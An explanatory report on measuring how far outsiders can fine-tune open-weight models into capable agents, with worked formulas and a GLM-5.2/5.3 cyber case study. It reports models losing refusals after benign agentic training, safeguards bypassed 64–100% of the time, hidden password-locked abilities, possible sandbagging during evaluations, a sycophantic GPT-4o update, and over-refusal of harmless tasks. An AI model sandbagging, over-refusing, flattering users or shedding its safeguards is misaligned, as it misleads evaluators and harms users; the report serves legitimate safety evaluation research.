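# Testing open-weight models for agentic capability under an assumed fine-tuning budget

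## Open weights, tool-like models and how training makes an agent

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Some of these models do little more than answer questions, but people can use published methods to train them into agents, which work through many steps toward a result with little human direction. A developer might reasonably regard a question-answering model as safer than an agent and give that as a reason for releasing it, but the safety of the release depends partly on what other people later turn the model into.

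### What a release gives away

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two units. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which covers everything after that, adapts the model to its uses and takes a great deal of labour but less computing power. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

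Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers. People use them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company can see and filter each request, close the account it came from, or replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

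The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made the same point in its 2024 report on open weights. A hosting site can take a model down, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could stop the sharing. Very large models are a partial exception because they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders are easier to enforce. NTIA also noted that customising a released model generally takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and expected the difference to grow.

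Companies can also choose an arrangement between these two. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which has released two open-weight models, describes a sequence that starts with API access for a small group and widens to monitored access for the public. Next comes a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can still monitor customers and cut off their access. Publishing the weights ends that control, but it also has benefits, including independent research and the ability to run a model on private data without sending that data to anyone.

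### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of the distinction between tools and agents, using Google Maps as his example of a tool. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

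Here, a tool-like model is one meant to answer or predict when asked, not to pursue goals through many actions of its own. An agent is a model, together with its surrounding software, that takes many steps in an environment to complete a task with little human direction. This definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the system to want anything. A program that spends an hour repairing someone's code counts as an agent even if it has no purpose beyond that job.

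Several researchers have proposed building very capable AI without agents at the centre. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called his version comprehensive AI services. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. His main example was translation. A translation system takes in a text, and its task ends when it outputs the translated text. It could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering without needing to plan anything beyond the translation. Drexler included agents as one product among many. He wrote that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents", and he conceded that people could use the same services to build dangerous autonomous agents.

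Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more specific design, the Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain the available observations. Another takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. To argue that the design is safe, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to cause the loss of human control they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove the goals, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

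The same paper explains how a user could undo this by asking the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, having other software do it, reporting what happened, and asking again. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues would use a second instance of the system to estimate the chance that an answer leads to harm and withhold the answer if that chance is above a set threshold. That could work on a company's servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the system without the guard. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards of this kind as trivial to disable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the design, has the same limit. It proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is itself dangerous when deployed behind such a guard. The proof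 does not cover deliberate misuse, and the paper acknowledges that such a predictor can still be part of an agentic system.

Ordinary language models start out closer to agency than the Scientist AI would. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but if its input includes a goal, it will produce what a person with that goal would plausibly have written. Post-training usually adds some goal-directedness.

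*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the classic reasons to doubt proposals to keep AI systems as tools. One is economic. If a person must approve each action, and the approvals take up half the total time, then even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the person becomes a larger share of the cost and the pressure to remove them grows. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult will learn and infer better than one that cannot. An agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps.

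One can accept Gwern's economic argument and still dispute the claim about intelligence. A modern language model learns most of what it knows by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking actions, and agentic training might add only a thin layer on top. This objection should give little comfort to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because a thin layer is probably also cheap to add, and the release supplies everything underneath it. The economic argument also implies that many people will have a reason to add it.

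### How a model becomes an agent

Suppose a software library reads spreadsheet files, and a user reports that it crashes on any file with a header row and no data. A programmer pastes the function that seems to be at fault into a tool-like model, reads the suggested correction, puts it in the right file and runs the tests. The programmer has done everything except write the few lines of the correction.

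Handing over the rest of the job begins with a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on producing training data for software agents, uses a scaffold called SWE-agent. On each turn SWE-agent prompts the model for a short piece of reasoning and one action, which either edits a file or runs a command on the computer. The scaffold executes the action, returns the result to the model and prompts it again. For the spreadsheet bug, a successful run might go as follows:

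1. Search the repository for the function that reads rows.
2. Write a few lines that reproduce the crash.
3. Change the function so that it accepts an empty table.
4. Run the reproduction and the existing tests again, and submit the change.

None of this changes the weights. A strong model may manage the work at once, but a model with no practice at it may fail even if it knows how to fix the function, because it writes commands in the wrong format or loses track of which file it has open.

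Supervised fine-tuning deals with much of that. It is further training on examples of the desired output, which here are recordings of whole attempts, including every thought, command and result. *SWE-smith* collects attempts at many tasks, keeps those that resolved the issue, and trains the "student" model on them. The recordings often come from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases, not specifically about agents, in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one.

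In the next stage, agentic reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at multi-step tasks, and training rewards the ones that succeed. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a typical setup. In each episode, the agent works on one software issue. The training system runs the agent's proposed change and, without human grading, bases the reward on whether the code compiles and passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does. Each round of training used 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 issues.

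A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. Suppose 8 of the 64 attempts at the spreadsheet bug pass and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125, so a passing attempt is 0.875 above it and a failing one is 0.125 below. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. This is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on successful attempts first taught the model to interact correctly with its environment, and more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning then refined it.

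According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), an agent called DeepSWE reached leading results among open-source systems with verified task completion as its only reward. This reward wastes information, because an attempt that finds the faulty function but gets one line wrong earns the same zero as an attempt that never opened the file. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this by adding a second, bounded score for each attempt to the test result. The larger limitation is that the method requires results a computer can check, which many kinds of work other than software repair don't provide.

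Training a tool and training an agent are also less distinct than this sequence suggests. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a stage of reinforcement learning on software problems without an agent scaffold also improved the model's results inside agent scaffolds. This is only one model in one field, but a developer who has trained a model only to answer coding questions well may already have done some of the training needed to make it an agent.

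### How benchmarks score agents

The usual test of agentic coding is SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from 12 GitHub repositories. A widely used subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 issues that people selected for clear problem statements and reliable grading. The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue, works until it submits a change, and passes only if all the tests for that issue pass. The resulting percentage describes a model in a particular scaffold with a particular step limit, so a fair comparison keeps both fixed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* does this by running several other open-weight models in the same environment with the same tools.

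Agents do not behave identically each time, which makes the number of attempts part of the score. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs where evaluators can afford them. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has probability p of completing some task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

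pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Evaluators do not know p, so they usually make n attempts, count the c that pass, and work out how often a random selection of k from the n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 attempts in 10 pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

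Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. One that always solves the same tenth of the tasks scores 10% on both. Another that solves every task one time in ten also scores 10% on pass@1, but 65% on pass@10. Which score matters depends on whether the user can check the results. A programmer with good tests can run ten attempts and keep the one that works, while someone with no way of checking has to use the first. The second agent is also the better candidate for reinforcement learning, since it produces some successes to reward on every task.

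Further training by other people can change an open-weight model's agentic test results a good deal. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* includes in its comparison one open-weight model that went from 6.4% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified after such training. If a developer puts a tool-like model into a scaffold before release, finds that it repairs very few bugs, and concludes that it is not an agent, that conclusion rests on a test of the current weights only. This leaves open what the test shows about a model that anyone can train further, and whether evaluators have to attempt that training themselves to find out. If they do, they must also decide how much money, time and skill to assume an outsider has, and how far the gap between the model as shipped and the model after training should count against releasing it.

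## Default behaviour, capability and what training can reach

A low score on agent tasks could mean that a model does not act as an agent in ordinary use, that prompting cannot make it act as one, or that fine-tuning on a modest budget cannot. Good evidence for the first claim can be worthless as evidence for the third.

### Four quantities

Take a fixed set of agent tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified. Let S(M, h) be the share that model M completes in set-up h, where h covers the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Call the released model M₀ and the set-up its developer recommends h₀. Then:

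- D = S(M₀, h₀) is the default score, the score of the model as shipped.
- P = max S(M₀, h), over all set-ups h, is the best score anyone could get by prompting and scaffolding alone.
- C(B) = max S(T(M₀), h), over all set-ups h and all training procedures T that cost at most B, is the capability ceiling at budget B.
- G(B) = C(B) − D is the elicitation gap.

A training procedure T is a complete set of choices about data, method, settings and length, and T(M₀) is the model produced by applying T to M₀. The attacker budget B is the money, computing time, data, skill and calendar time that an evaluator assumes an outsider will use. B is strictly a list of limits, but a single sum of money is easier to write down.

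The default score comes closest to measuring propensity, which is what a model tends to do in given conditions, as opposed to what it can do. It is imperfect because a model that attempts a task and fails scores zero, just like one that never attempts it. Evaluators can only tell the two apart by reading the records of the runs.

Leaving the model unchanged counts as a training procedure with zero cost, so D ≤ P ≤ C(B). The ceiling C(B) can't fall as the budget B grows, and it is only meaningful if the budget is limited. With no limit, an outsider could ignore the released weights and train a new model from scratch, so C would measure the state of the art instead of the release.

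Suppose a model completes 4% of the tasks as shipped and 9% with the best scaffold its evaluators can build. The evaluators then try three training runs, each costing under $10,000, and the resulting models score 15%, 22% and 19%. They know that C($10,000) is at least 22% and that the elicitation gap is at least 18 percentage points.

### Why a test finds only a lower bound

Those three runs come from an enormous set of procedures that someone could buy for $10,000. The best result from the whole set cannot be lower than the best of the three, but it can be much higher, so the runs give only a lower bound. More failed runs would not establish an upper bound unless the evaluators also had an argument that covers the procedures they did not try.

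*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers a useful way to divide up what such a test misses. The paper studies AI agents whose job is to train other models, and separates their strategy (the training algorithm, the source of data and the order of stages) from their execution (formatting the data, tuning the settings and fixing bugs). If V\* is the best score any strategy could reach, V\*(s) the best score that strategy s could reach, and V the score actually achieved, then

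V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s)] + [V\*(s) − V]

The first bracket is the loss from choosing the wrong strategy, and the second is the loss from carrying out the chosen strategy badly. The agents in the study steadily reduced the second loss but kept their initial strategy, so the first never shrank.

Human evaluators with a deadline could easily settle on one approach and keep refining it too. If they choose supervised fine-tuning on one collection of recordings, refine it for a month and see the score level off at 22%, they have some evidence that refining it further would add little. They have no evidence about how much a different approach would add. A team with better recordings, or one that added reinforcement learning, might pass 22% on its first day.

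Even a lower bound can be too high. If an evaluator trains twenty versions of a model, tests them all on the same small set of tasks and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Training data that contains the answers inflates the score further. The usual remedy is to choose the version using one set of tasks and score it on another.

The ceiling also rises over time, as people publish new methods that an outsider can afford, so a measured value needs a date as well as a budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and officials discussed in May, asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment,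 the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. For an open-weight model, evaluators should also document the training they tried and what it cost.

### Where evaluators' definitions differ

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits Shevlane and colleagues with distinguishing, in 2023, tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for propensity, the tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. A forum essay, *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, describes propensity tests as measuring which behaviours a model prioritises over others.

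Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the distinction into mathematics. In the standard model of test-taking, a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

and a controls how sharply success rises around b. More ability always helps. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they gave each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiplied two such curves:

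A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

A is a scaling factor that brings the peak to 1. If b₂ is infinite, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that takes too much risk picks the 1% chance and one that takes too little picks the $10, and neither error comes from a lack of ability.

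They applied the model to six families of language models and four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted results better than either alone.

Readiness to act without instructions looks like a propensity of the same type. A model with too little of it stops after every step to ask for permission, and a model with too much does things nobody requested. But propensities can be easy to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends this work to more traits, uses system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) to shift models along each scale. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can write its system prompt.

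Definitions of capability evaluation conflict more openly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that arguments for a model's safety often assume that it cannot do harm with a capability it did not show in tests. In their view, evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this view commonplace in the field. By contrast, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for setting an upper bound on how particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To get this bound, evaluators use a team of testers in place of the people who might misuse the model, and the team must be at least as dangerous as those people.

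Much of this conflict arises because a release decision requires an upper bound on capability, while the experiments provide a lower bound. To get from one to the other, evaluators have to argue that no outsider would do better than their testers did, which is much harder when the outsiders include every research group that can download the weights.

Redwood Research also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. The first is to bound what people could achieve by scaffolding or fine-tuning a model, and the second is to bound what the model might do by itself if real use unlocks behaviour that the tests did not. C(B) serves the first purpose. A model that secretly held back during an evaluation would be a problem for the second, and would also make D and P misleadingly low.

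Evaluators also disagree about whether training counts as elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of models that criticise one another, but not fine-tuning, so it describes P. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid abilities in language models behind a password and then tried to recover them without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompting with examples worked moderately well. An evaluator who stops at P may therefore miss abilities that are already in the weights, as well as any that training could add.

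### What "non-agentic" can mean

A model might fail as an agent because it tends not to act, because it lacks a skill the work requires, or because it isn't properly connected to an environment. All three problems produce the same low benchmark score, but some cost much more to fix than others.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a rough way to predict how much of the budget a gain will take. They sort behaviours by what a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. Some behaviours it already produces reliably. Others are rare but appear if one samples many attempts. Others require a series of unlikely steps, and some are out of reach altogether. Li and Liu reserve "elicitation" for making reachable behaviours more likely and call the rest "creation". This distinction doesn't affect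 the ceiling C(B), since an outsider who creates an ability within the budget has it just the same, but it helps explain why some gains take little of the budget.

For two possible responses, y and z, they derive how reinforcement learning changes the odds when a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point:

ln(q(y) / q(z)) = ln(p(y) / p(z)) + (R(y) − R(z)) / β

Here p is a response's probability before training, q is its probability at the optimum of training, and R is its reward. Suppose that a model asked to repair a program explains the fix 900 times in 1,000 and starts making the repair once. If the repair earns a reward of 1 and the explanation earns 0, then at β = 0.2 the trained model starts the repair a sixth as often as it explains the fix. At β = 0.1 it starts the repair about 24 times as often. A modest change in a training setting can therefore reverse a model's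 default behaviour without teaching it anything new.

**A model that refuses to act** may still have every skill an agent needs, because refusal is a disposition. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the interface. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, run as plain tool-using agents, never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. When the researchers added a safety scaffold with an explicit refusal tool, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) groups refusals with CAPTCHAs and server failures as incidental obstacles that an evaluator should work around when looking for a model's best performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on some tests because it refused them, and such scores are almost no evidence about C(B).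 Training easily changes refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

A model may write a sensible plan but then send a malformed tool call, such as a command with a missing bracket, which the scaffold rejects. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) cautions against reading a single failed item as a lack of capability, because the fault may lie in how the software parsed the answer. The paper looks instead for a consistent pattern across similar tasks. But malformed calls can be very consistent and still reflect little more than a formatting mismatch between the model and its tools. A more forgiving scaffold may fix them without any training. If not, fine-tuning on a small set of correctly formatted examples probably will, since Li and Liu place format control among the behaviours that training merely stabilises. An evaluator can check whether the planning is sound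 by repairing the brackets by hand and letting the run continue.

**A raw pretrained model.** Without chat training, a model that receives a bug report may respond with more bug reports, because that plausibly continues the document. It has no settled disposition for or against acting, and mainly lacks an interface. If the prompt looks like the record of a programmer's session, continuing it is nearly the same as doing the work, and raw pretrained models have solved some agent tasks this way. The default score is least informative for these models, because h₀ barely exists. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions supplies the missing interface.

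**A model that acts well for three steps and then drifts** does lack a skill, but the shortfall can be smaller than it looks. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the model completes three steps 73% of the time and thirty steps only 4% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it completes thirty steps 74% of the time. Reinforcement learning can start from the 4%, since 64 attempts at such a task have a 94% chance of producing at least one success to reward. On a 100-step task, the same model would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would almost always produce no success to reward. Li and Liu would call that a barrier. A trainer could get past it with shorter tasks, partial rewards or recordings from a stronger model, all of which add to the cost. Real errors also aren't independent. If the model drifts because it loses track of its instructions,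 a scaffold that repeats them at every step may help more than training.

A model may lack the relevant knowledge because its developer filtered a subject out of the pretraining data or trained the finished model to forget it. Calling such a model "non-agentic" is inaccurate, because it may handle long tasks well in any other subject. Rewarding successes won't help if the model never succeeds. The knowledge has to come from outside, through new training data or documents the model consults as it works. Li and Liu note that demonstrations can carry information the original model lacked. Most of the budget then goes to obtaining good material and recognising errors in it, so an evaluator who expresses B only in computing time will misjudge this case badly. If later training only suppressed the knowledge, the model belongs with the password-locked ones in *The Elicitation Game*, and a little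 fine-tuning may restore what was suppressed.

### Refusals after ordinary agent training

Developers often rely on refusals as a safeguard, so it matters whether they last when other people fine-tune the model. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning five chat models on recordings of harmless agent work. They trained three open-weight models to navigate websites and, separately, to solve problems by writing code. They trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the code data only.

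The tests of useful ability were 165 tasks on realistic websites and 124 text-based household tasks that an agent solves through code. The safety tests used WebDojo, a set of simulated websites built for the study. Its harmful tasks include buying illegal goods and posting abuse, and 63 of them were kept for the final evaluation. The code agents were tested on about 2,000 risky programming requests, such as deleting critical system files, from an existing benchmark. The table gives each score before and after fine-tuning.

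| Model | Agent type | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
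| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training on harmless ones. Refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, both on web tasks, they rose from 2 in 63 to 3 for GLM-4 and to 8 for Qwen2.5.

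Qwen2.5 refused more often after training but still completed four times as many harmful web tasks. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed at least 82% of them, so most of its apparent safety came from its inability to use websites well. Llama's web results also show a change in its willingness to attempt harmful tasks, since its refusals fell from 20 of 63 to 5. An evaluator who recorded only the share of harmful tasks completed would have seen a low number for both models before training, and could not have told whether they were refusing the tasks or failing at them.

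These were small models, and WebDojo's harmful tasks need four steps at most. The figures also vary within the paper, which elsewhere reports that the fine-tuned Llama web agent never refused. The exact size of the effect therefore deserves less weight than its direction, which other work supports. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to search. The models' refusals mostly survived in normal use but broke down under a stress test, where the safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar effect without changing the weights, in agents given reusable written procedures refined only on harmless tasks. The agents got better at those tasks but also carried out more unsafe actions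 when they received harmful requests.

This loss of refusals can be limited. Hahm and colleagues restored many refusals by adding automatically chosen words to the start of each response, which lowered performance on harmless tasks by an average of 1.8 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that largely preserves refusals where standard fine-tuning on mathematics problems substantially weakened them. Both methods work only if whoever trains or runs the model chooses to apply them.

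## Measured gaps between released models and their further-trained versions

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On August 14 it announced a successor, GLM-5.3, with the weights to follow two weeks later. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model and every gain comes from post-training. The difference between their scores is therefore a rough measure of the elicitation gap, or how much further training could add to weights that anyone could already download.

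GLM-5.2 was already a capable agent. It scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. The case therefore shows how far training can improve an existing agent, but gives only indirect evidence of how far training can turn a tool-like model into one.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai applied its GLM-5.2 training recipe, which includes reinforcement learning, to a larger and more varied set of environments (simulated workspaces in which a model attempts tasks). In one, the model worked in a machine learning engineer's setup and had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. The method splits the record of a long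 attempt into compacted segments so that the model can learn from long jobs as well as short ones.

Z.ai needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them, along with some of the reward signals. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts. The grader's verdict counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. An outside group that wanted to repeat the work would face the same shortage and could also use agents to build environments. GLM-5.3 would also help somewhat with the training. It scores 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

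Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's card describes the model's skill at computer attacks as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected. The DeepLearning.AI article reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Z.ai meant to improve the model at discovering flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. An outsider who trained GLM-5.2 only on ordinary programming tasks, such as fixing spreadsheet bugs, should therefore not expect the same result.

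### Scores before and after

The most striking change is on ExploitBench, where Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. This public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University covers 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark runs the attack and checks for 16 capabilities, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses).

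On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 similar tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours each and 39 within six. GLM-5.3 solved 105 and 130 within the same limits. The gain was much smaller on CyberGym, where the model has to confirm known vulnerabilities in source code by triggering errors. The score there rose from 77.2% to 84.5%.

Results outside security vary just as widely. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Its scores rose from 81.0% to 88.2% on version 2.1 and from 4.6% to 28.3% on the much harder version 3.0. Scores on AutomationBench rose from 26.2% to 48.2%, while those on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 105 tasks, rose only from 23.8% to 28.5%.

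The developer produced these figures for its own product. The card gives detailed settings for GLM-5.3 on most tests but doesn't indicate whether GLM-5.2 ran under the same ones, so part of any gain could come from a better scaffold. The ExploitBench result is the most reliable of these figures because outside testers have since checked it.

### What outside testers concluded about GLM-5.2

In an assessment completed on July 8, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for the newer Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

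The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in the same month. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran it ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

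AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed frontier closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network result as the weaker evidence because it had fewer network simulations. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. Evaluators need to know which in order to predict the effect of further training, because agentic training directly targets the ability to keep a long task going.

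Both institutes tested GLM-5.2 as released. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers at the settings Z.ai recommends, and left the model's built-in safeguards in place. CAISI describes no further training. AISI says that it did no specific elicitation and that its set-up therefore probably slightly underestimates the models' maximum capability.

"Slightly" is a reasonable description of the gain from better prompts and tools, but further training added much more. CAISI (2026) published its assessment on July 17, and four weeks later Z.ai announced a version of the same base model with more than twice the exploit score. Neither institute was wrong about GLM-5.2. In the notation introduced earlier, they had measured D, or something close to P. Z.ai's result raised the known lower bound on C(B), for a budget B that nobody outside Z.ai knows.

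CAISI did apply this reasoning to refusals. In its safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ExploitBench tasks. CAISI called these results a lower bound on misuse because anyone with the weights can remove refusals. The capability scores should likewise be treated as lower bounds on what the model can do.

### What they found in GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the underlying count of working exploits as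 50 in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, which is a reason to look for other evidence, but CAISI's assessment is consistent with Anthropic's.

Whether or not the September testers tried any further training of their own, their scores are again only lower bounds.

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the most informative comparison, because it gave both models the same test under the same conditions. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the results. GLM-5.3, the newer model, at first looked far worse, scoring 3.8% on ExploitBench against 17.5% for GLM-5.2. The institute then examined the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working attacks without submitting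 them.

The institute then corrected three settings that controlled whether the scaffold sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it on the next turn, kept that reasoning in the context, and explicitly requested the reasoning mode. With these changes, GLM-5.3 scored 52.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.0%. GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 did not reach it on any.

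The change of scaffold shifted GLM-5.3's score by 48 percentage points, more than the 31-point gap between the two models under the corrected settings. Had the institute stopped after its first run, it would have reported that the model had become worse at attacks after two months of development. The error was easy to catch only because other people had already published high scores. An evaluator who tests a new model before release has no published scores to compare against, and a scaffold that suits the original model may not suit the further-trained version.

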